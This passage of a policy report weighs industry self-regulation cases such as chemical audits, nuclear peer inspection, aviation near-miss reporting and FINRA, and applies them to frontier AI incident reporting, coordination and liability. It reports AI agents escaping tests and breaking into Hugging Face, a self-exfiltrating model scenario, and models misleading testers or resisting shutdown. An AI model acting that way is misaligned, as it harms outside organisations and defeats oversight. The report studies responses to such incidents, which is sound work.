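The audits may have achieved little because they checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. The programme set no limit on a plant's emissions, so an auditor could confirm that a plant held its review meetings and kept its records without finding out whether it was clean by the standards of its industry.

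By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to an estimate cited in a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Non-members therefore had to do much of the same work, so the audits could add less.

Audits may also take years to have an effect. The preliminary results in the draft showed some relative improvement among members in 2009 and 2010. But those years included a deep recession, which could have reduced production more at some companies than at others. The final study did not find an average effect.

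### Environmental management standards

ISO 14001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched it in 1996. To qualify, a factory has to review its environmental practices, write a plan, decide who is responsible for what, and correct problems. The factory can itself declare that it meets the standard, but ISO strongly encourages an outside audit. Setting up the system and having it audited can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not limit how much a factory may pollute.

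Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean air rules. They modelled which facilities chose to join and used the results to adjust their estimate of the effect of joining. Facilities that had broken the rules about half the time were more likely to join than those that had always or never complied, possibly because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

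Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. This is a large effect, since the average facility was out of compliance for about 42 days a year. But the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for self-selection. They report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified facilities 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year.

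Their main model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it joins. They argue that this is reasonable because clean air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution, and they report that their results don't depend on the assumption. They also acknowledge that other voluntary programmes could explain some of the improvement, because they did not know which ones the facilities had joined.

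There is some evidence that the standard also reduced pollution itself. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a separate study of over 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, by Michael Toffel, found that the standard attracted companies with better than average records, which then improved further. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might effectively reduce toxic releases at large firms. But Vidovic and colleagues' draft also cites a 2005 study by King and others in which certification was not associated with lower emissions.

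Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits make it harder for companies to join a programme without doing what it requires. Later evidence from Responsible Care weakens this explanation, because the chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and saw no clear improvement. Every member of the association had to get certified, while factories adopted ISO 14001 by choice or because a customer such as Ford asked for it. Factories that volunteer for an audit may be better managed in ways that no statistical model can fully capture.

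Reviews that cover many programmes are no more encouraging. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier studies in 2008 and found that, on the whole, participants in voluntary environmental programmes improved no more than non-participants. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a review of schemes that certify goods and services, found 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found benefits. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), an analysis of 103 studies of 23 programmes, describes the research as inconclusive, partly because most researchers had studied one programme at a time and so could not compare designs.

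In 2010, Jodi Short and Toffel examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can usefully supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

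### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and gives the plant an overall rating.

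INPO does not publish the ratings, but chief executives hear them at private meetings with their peers. An executive whose plant gets a low rating therefore has to face the people who could suffer if the plant has an accident. The ratings also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own.

INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency with the power to fine an operator or shut down a reactor. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

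Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Consistent with this, the average American reactor went from several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year at the start of the 1980s to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. All the operators joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this as a general difficulty in concentrated industries.

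INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

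The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976. NASA has no power to discipline pilots and no stake in any airline.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System a report of anything that seemed unsafe. Safety analysts read the report and may call the person for details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding it to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they also send out an alert.

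The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish people, except where a report concerns an accident or a crime. It also offers limited immunity for violations it discovers in other ways. Suppose FAA radar shows that a pilot climbed 500 feet above the assigned altitude. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

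NASA has received around two million reports. This is good evidence that people will report near misses if doing so protects them and the organisation collecting the reports cannot punish them. The total doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but over that time airlines also installed equipment that warns of nearby terrain and other aircraft, and trained crews better. NASA also cautions that the number of reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. An increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots are reporting to protect their licences.

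### Stockbroking: compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' regulator that inspired the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is a private organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the industry.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business.

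These powers have not kept repeat offenders out of the industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards, but 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year.

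Nobody can tell whether misconduct would have been much worse without FINRA, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside the system. But the three economists could do their research only because FINRA requires brokers to disclose complaints and penalties, then publishes the records. The public can use the same records to look up an adviser before handing over money.

### Which conditions were present

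King and Lenox concluded from Responsible Care that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can find out how a member behaves and have no stake in protecting it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King later listed three features of more effective programmes: pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

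The table compares the cases on four conditions. The last row describes frontier AI in early December 2026.

| Case | Sanctions | Outside checks | Does one firm's accident hurt the others? | Regulator in reserve | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Expulsion, which the association never used | None required | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Yes, for pollution that the law covered | No fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
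| Responsible Care from 2005 | Possible loss of membership | Independent auditors | Yes | Yes, with laws covering most of the original programme | No clear further effect |
| ISO 14001 | Weak; a factory can fail its audit | Usually independent auditors | Only slightly | Yes, environmental agencies | Mostly favourable, but disputed |
| INPO | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, possible referral to the NRC | Peers from other companies; separate NRC inspections | Yes, very strongly | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Large improvements, but no comparison group |
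| Aviation reporting | None; it offers protection instead | NASA analyses reports but does not inspect airlines | Yes, through public confidence in flying | Yes, the FAA | Heavy use; effect on accidents unknown |
| FINRA | Fines, suspensions and bans | FINRA examiners; the SEC checks FINRA | Partly, through investors' trust | Yes, the SEC | Repeat misconduct persists; no comparison group |
| Frontier AI | None from joint industry bodies; fines under some laws | At some companies, mostly on negotiated terms | Partly, through reputation and new rules | Strongest in the EU; limited in the United States | Incomplete; companies have kept some promises and weakened others |

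Frontier AI now most resembles Responsible Care around the time it switched to outside audits. A well-known accident has damaged the industry's reputation, companies mostly write their own standards, and outside checks are beginning. The chemical industry's experience suggests these checks may change little if auditors look only at whether a company has procedures.

The table cannot show which condition matters most, because it has only seven rows and some conditions tend to occur together. INPO, for example, has peer inspections, financial penalties, a strong shared interest and a powerful regulator, so nobody can say how it would perform without one of them. The aviation system also differs from the others because its purpose is to gather information. It works without sanctions for that reason, and because the FAA enforces the rules separately.

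### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did when they founded INPO. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly with regulated prices, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia. If Anthropic showed Google how it had fixed a dangerous training method, it might also reveal how it makes its models more capable.

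AI companies are also less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear plant operators were. Another reactor accident might have led the public to demand that every plant in the country close, whereas customers may respond to an AI incident by moving to a rival. The Hugging Face break-in brought scrutiny to several developers, but it did not threaten all of them with closure.

Nuclear inspectors and airline safety experts also work with technology that changes slowly. An inspector who has seen 30 reactors knows what a well-run control room looks like. But an evaluator who joins an AI company may be studying a kind of behaviour that no model showed a year earlier, and the company may replace the model before the evaluator's report comes out.

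The immunity that encourages pilots to report would need changes to work in AI. It protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, most of whom could lose a licence. An AI engineer has no licence and may be more afraid of being fired or sued by an employer. The company has other worries, such as lawsuits, fines and a fall in its share price, so a promise that reassured one of them might not reassure the other.

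The best studies in this section are also about routine pollution, which factories release every day and can measure. The greatest concern in AI is a rare catastrophe, and yearly averages are a poor measure of rare events. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure for this reason. Research on chemical accidents is closer to the AI case, but those accidents are still frequent enough to count across thousands of plants.

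Researchers could not yet repeat even the pollution studies for AI. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals to the same register every year. They noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, no common measure of harm, and no public register that covers companies outside voluntary schemes.

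## Would more coordination help, and what form could it take?

More coordination would probably help most when one company or country needs to warn another quickly. It would help less when nobody has noticed a problem. A single set of rules for everyone could make oversight worse if the rules were weak and governments could not set stricter ones.

### Why companies underinvest in a joint response

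Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and don't explain what developers, cloud providers and governments should do together if prevention fails.

Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most, but doubts that it can be perfect. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape in ten years is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

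Preparing for such an event is what economists call a public good. Many organisations benefit, but only a few have to slow down, limit what they release, or pay for staff and equipment that mostly sit idle. Suppose an alarm system costs 10 to build and is worth 6 to each of three AI companies. A company that built it alone would lose 4, so none does. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 3.33 and gain 2.67 overall.

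Even then, they may not reach an agreement. If two companies paid 5 each, each would have a net gain of 1, while the third would gain 6 without paying. Each company would prefer that the other two pay, so all three may wait.

Some systems also need money from outside the industry. Suppose a better alarm costs 24, is again worth 6 to each of the three companies, and is worth 20 to the hospitals and banks that an escaped agent might break into. The total benefit is 38, but only 18 of that goes to the companies, so they would lose 6 between them even if they shared the cost. A government would have to contribute or make the companies pay.

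Mengesha gives two further reasons for underinvestment. Companies like to keep their intentions vague to leave themselves room to bargain with regulators and rivals. They also worry about committing to act at the wrong point, since a false alarm damages their credibility and missing a real one lets harm build up.

Parts of Mengesha's account need updating. It says the frameworks make firm promises to halt, but Anthropic dropped its general promise in February 2026. There are also more places to coordinate than the paper suggests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats, and Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a government plan for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about cybersecurity flaws. But sharing information does not settle who will do what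 in an emergency.

### Exchanging plans in advance

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would choose a list of possible crises, which a public authority would keep. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. The list could be public, with access to the plans restricted.

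In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The developer might plan to ask a cloud provider to search for copies. The provider might plan to search its customers' machines only if the government asks, and the government might plan to ask only after the developer proves that a copy exists, which the developer can't do without the search. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they would leave the model running, a problem that anyone who read all three beforehand could see.

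Conditional plans could also get the alarm system built. If each company promised to pay a third of the cost provided the other two did the same, none would risk paying 10 alone. A company could still refuse, hoping the others would go ahead without it, and the registry would show the refusal but would not penalize it.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. These incentives would need new laws or public money. A basic version of the scheme needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a few companies and one government could start it fairly cheaply.

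The basic version relies on organisations filing honest plans. Mengesha concedes that they may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a registry could create false confidence. Exercises would expose some of these plans. A company's lawyers might also object that a detailed plan would help someone sue the company if it later acted differently.

The panel also has to anticipate the right kind of crisis. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of OpenAI's agents would organise an attack through a system for installing software, so a broader scenario, such as a test agent getting into an outside organisation's network, would have been more useful.

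The evidence supports Mengesha's diagnosis better than the proposed remedy. In economic experiments modelled on climate change, players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. AI companies face similar uncertainty about when a model becomes dangerous. They could learn each other's intentions by exchanging plans, but this would not resolve that uncertainty.

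Mengesha also uses international health rules as a model, because they require governments to report certain outbreaks quickly. Countries' ability to carry out those rules has lagged behind their formal commitments. Mengesha sees this as a reason to start early with AI, but it also shows that filing a plan is not enough without the staff and equipment to follow it.

### The case for several sets of rules

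The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that incompatible national rules are a reality companies must learn to navigate, "not a failure." It predicts that governance will develop where people use AI, such as banks, hospitals and city governments. This makes sense for credit decisions and medical diagnoses, which raise different problems. The argument is less persuasive for frontier models, because the same model may serve both the bank and the hospital, and many of the incidents of 2026 began in tests before deployment.

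A better defence of fragmentation comes from research on polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities deal with the same problem. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did much to develop the idea. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, including some that their users had managed successfully for generations without a central authority.

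Governments that set different rules can learn from each other's results, but only if someone publishes them. New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so researchers may eventually learn whether the shorter deadline produces earlier or less accurate reports. They won't learn whether a broader definition of an incident works better, because New York copied California's definition.

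Authorities can also make up for one another's failures. When California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold, the European Commission could still ask questions. If California's definition had been the only one, no regulator could have cited a reporting rule. Similarly, when the US government reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute, other evaluators could continue their work.

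A single standard has weaknesses of its own. Governments may agree only on what the least demanding of them will accept, a risk that participants raised in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues. Some also complained that small organisations and civil society have little access to international standard-setting. A large developer that can send staff to every meeting may get rules that suit it. A standard is also slow to change once many countries have adopted it, while AI companies release new models every few months.

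However, Ostrom's successful cases do not show that every collection of independent authorities will work. The users of an irrigation canal could usually see who was taking too much water, and they punished people who kept breaking the rules. AI companies can't see each other's training runs, and neither can most regulators. Separate authorities also respond poorly to an emergency that crosses several borders overnight.

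Mengesha also favours a polycentric approach and considers binding global rules unrealistic for now. The paper recommends starting with national registries, bilateral agreements or groups of companies, using procedures that can later be joined. This seems sensible because governments need common forms, emergency contacts and a shared severity scale to help each other quickly, but can keep different penalties, reporting thresholds and investigators.

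### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the reporting laws in American states and the EU. The table lists each one with a 2026 event that shows why it might help.

| Recommendation | Relevant event | Main cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet weeks before they attacked anyone | Many more reports to write and read | Trivial reports could bury serious ones |
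| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test | More confidential research in government hands | A leak could expose unreleased models |
| Investigate serious cases independently | METR and Redwood agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards | Skilled investigators with access to the company | Few qualified people have no ties to AI companies |
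| Make agents easier to trace to their operator | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week after it ended | New technical systems | A misbehaving agent might hide or fake its identity |
| Specify which data companies must keep | OpenAI's repairs wiped the agents' first message board | Storage and security | Detailed logs may contain private data |
| Try out safe harbours | OpenAI's leaders knew about the German wiki for weeks | Authorities give up some ways to punish | Careless companies could escape responsibility |
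| Require companies to fix failures and share lessons | No rule made Anthropic warn rivals about its contractor's faulty test setup | Follow-up inspections | Details could help attackers before others fix the same flaw |

California, New York and Illinois could each adopt most of these by changing their laws. The EU could adopt some through its Code of Practice, but changing the definition of a serious incident would mean amending the AI Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

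The first two recommendations address the clearest gap in the laws. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the White House's confidential framework for testing models has a similar gap, with no process for companies to report publicly when an advanced model causes a real-world incident before its release.

The law could require companies to report dangerous near misses and let them report other near misses voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and discusses how voluntary reporting can work alongside mandatory reporting above a threshold. CSET recommends a similar combination, plus a third channel for reports from the public and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

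The industry would probably learn more from an investigation agency than from another reporting form. A report contains only what a company already knows and is willing to write down. Investigators with legal powers could have asked who dismissed OpenAI's June alert and why. But such an agency would be expensive and have to compete with AI companies for experts.

Danger can also come from outside the frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model often can't see what happens after someone downloads it, so Matias and Zhang also want reports from the businesses that build and deploy AI systems. They would judge risk by what an agent can do and where people use it, not by the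 computing power used to train it.

They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists do not yet have a reliable way to minimise this. An independent investigator could be just as wrong about a model's motives as Anthropic's staff were in July.

### Candid reports and legal liability

A company that reports an incident gives others evidence to use against it. California can fine large developers for some violations of SB 53, but private citizens can't sue them for breaking its reporting rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The victim of a break-in may still be able to sue for negligence, and prosecutors can use older laws, as California did against OpenAI.

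The company's financial incentive can be written as a simple comparison. Let R be the amount it expects to lose by reporting, C the amount it would lose if it hid the incident and someone found out, and p the probability of being found out. Reporting is cheaper only if:

R < p × C

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in legal claims, discovery of a cover-up would cost $100 million, and the chance of discovery is 20%. Hiding the incident has an expected cost of $20 million, so it is $30 million cheaper than reporting. Managers may still report it to prevent harm or keep their employees' trust, but the law would give them a financial reason not to.

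Reporting would become the cheaper option if the chance of discovery rose above 50%, the cost of a cover-up rose above $250 million, or the cost of reporting fell below $20 million. Independent investigators and better logs would raise the chance of discovery. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would raise the cost of a cover-up, and a safe harbour to reduce the cost of an honest report. A safe harbour works best alongside the other measures, because a company that expects never to be caught gains little from it.

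The Trump administration has both warned AI companies and sought their cooperation. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the head of the force, said in an interview that companies were responsible if their products hacked websites (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). In the same interview, he called for "candid and comprehensive" discussions with them, but a company that expects punishment is unlikely to be very candid.

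By November, officials were offering incentives instead. Members of the force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to an unnamed official in a Bloomberg story relayed by Shorouk News. They thought the agencies' standards for taking action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information.

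Accounts differ on whom this would protect. Bloomberg's story presents it as an incentive for AI companies. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed their defences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* similarly reports discussion of letting infrastructure operators disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

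If an escaped agent broke into a hospital whose defences had been adequate a year earlier, there would be a good case for not punishing the hospital. Protecting the agent's developer would be harder to justify, because the developer was in a better position to prevent the attack. In either case, the agencies could waive only their own penalties and couldn't stop a state attorney general or an injured patient from suing.

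This makes liability a coordination problem too. If California promised not to use a company's report against it, the company would still have to consider what the European Commission, a federal agency or a victim in Texas might do with the same facts. Its lawyers would write the report with whichever reader could harm the company most in mind. Congress could offer broader protection than any state, but it couldn't bind the EU.

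The United States has a partial model in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks and voluntarily share information about cyber threats. As of mid-November, the law was due to lapse in early December unless Congress extended it again. Even if it continues, it would be a poor fit for incidents such as an AI agent making an unauthorised payment or sending a false tip to the police, because it was written for cyber threats.

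A safe harbour can protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. Under that design, prosecutors could not use the report as evidence, but they could still bring a case using logs and witnesses they found independently. Victims would keep their right to compensation. Companies would lose the protection if they reported late, left out important facts or failed to warn the people affected. Without these conditions, a company could send the government thousands of vague reports just to gain protection.

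Full immunity would encourage more reports, but it could also have prevented California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which may reveal facts OpenAI never volunteered. Near misses are the best place to start because nobody has been harmed, so no victim would lose a claim. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible for the same reason. Officials could protect near-miss reports for two years, see whether companies sent useful ones, and then decide whether to include more serious incidents.

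### Singapore's reporting pilot

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to the Straits Times article *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

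Only the countries that want to take part would have to agree. They would need some staff and a secure way to communicate, which makes this the cheapest new reporting channel under discussion. Wong expects governments and businesses to share what they learn from using AI, including failures and near misses that no law requires them to report. For example, if an AI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, Australian officials could warn Singapore to check its own health systems.

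The strongest objection to the pilot is that it might not reach the people who know most about the incidents. The companies behind the best-known incidents of 2026 are all American, and a foreign government might hear about an incident only when the company or the victim discloses it. Australia learned of the Medicare case after 84 days, and a link between Australia and Singapore would not have shortened that delay. Confidentiality could also be a problem, since a country may not want others to know about weaknesses in its public services.

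Many countries have little to connect to such a network. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information, which may miss unpublished arrangements, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also calls for coordinated reporting across borders. Experts at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it, which suggests that the idea has some support in China, although the report does not represent the Chinese government's position.

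### Connecting existing rules

"Anchors and Hooks" is a way of linking AI rules without making them identical. It comes from *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that experts discussed at a dialogue in April 2026. An anchor is a document that serves as a common foundation, and a hook is another document's connection to it. Tanner and colleagues give the example of a reporting framework from the G7's Hiroshima process. Risk management rules can build on this framework, which can in turn connect to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

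Incident forms could use the same approach. California asks for four pieces of information, while the EU also asks for the root cause and corrective measures. If both accepted a common first page with the date, the system involved and a short description, a company could send them that page within 72 hours and add the extra details for the EU later. Neither would have to change its definition of an incident.

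The maintainers of such a map would need to agree on which documents count as anchors, and companies would save work only if regulators accepted each other's forms. Keeping the map current would take the most work, since participants in the discussion pointed out that the rules can change within a week. They also warned against "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as anchors that the label loses its value.

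One participant distinguished between interoperable systems and compatible laws. Incident databases are interoperable if they can exchange records and match each other's terms, while laws are compatible if a company can obey them all, even if their requirements differ. Officials who confuse the two may present a political choice, such as leaving near misses out of a law, as something the database requires.

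The best argument against Anchors and Hooks is that it can connect only rules that already exist. It would reduce duplicated work and make definitions easier to compare, but if no law required a company to report an escape, even a perfect map of the existing rules would only make that gap easier to see.

### One federal rule for the United States

A federal law could go further by pre-empting, or replacing, state AI laws. The White House called for this in March 2026, arguing that its national framework could succeed only if it applied uniformly across the country. Congress had already rejected a proposal in 2025 to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years, with 99 votes against and 1 in favor, according to FedScoop. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that opponents have included state lawmakers, attorneys general and some of Trump's own allies.

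Newer proposals would replace at least some state duties with federal ones. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would make large developers report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The bill would also require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, outside evaluation and risk disclosure.

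According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill would apply to companies that develop very large models and have either over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The spending test would cover a rich start-up with few customers, which can escape California's fines. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 came close to causing that much harm.

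Members of Congress have their own bills. The *Gladewater Mirror* article *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes one from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if nobody was hurt. Companies could file a first report in good faith and complete it later. A bipartisan group introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

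Any of these would need a majority in the House, enough votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and probably the president's signature. Democrats are due to control both chambers from January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, so they and Trump would have to strike a bargain to pass a law. The administration had not announced any compulsory reporting rule by mid-November.

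Companies would save some money by filing one report, though the state forms are short and nearly identical. Those savings would matter less than losing state experiments and state officials who can act when the federal government does not. If Congress copied California's narrow definition and barred states from adding to it, companies would not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in any state, and California could no longer fix its own law.

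A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum and letting states require more. Companies would still have to track differences between states, which supporters of pre-emption want to end. Their objection is reasonable for rules on how to build a model, since a developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas. It is much weaker for incident reports, because a company can give California extra information without changing its model.

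Pre-emption could also change who pays for harm. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that in March the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully. This would mainly cover cases where criminals misuse a model. It would not obviously protect a company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems without being told to, so Congress would need to address that case separately.

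Companies could also file a single report without Congress overriding the states, because the laws of California and Illinois let suitable federal reporting standards replace their own. A state that later found the federal system too weak could still pass a stricter law.
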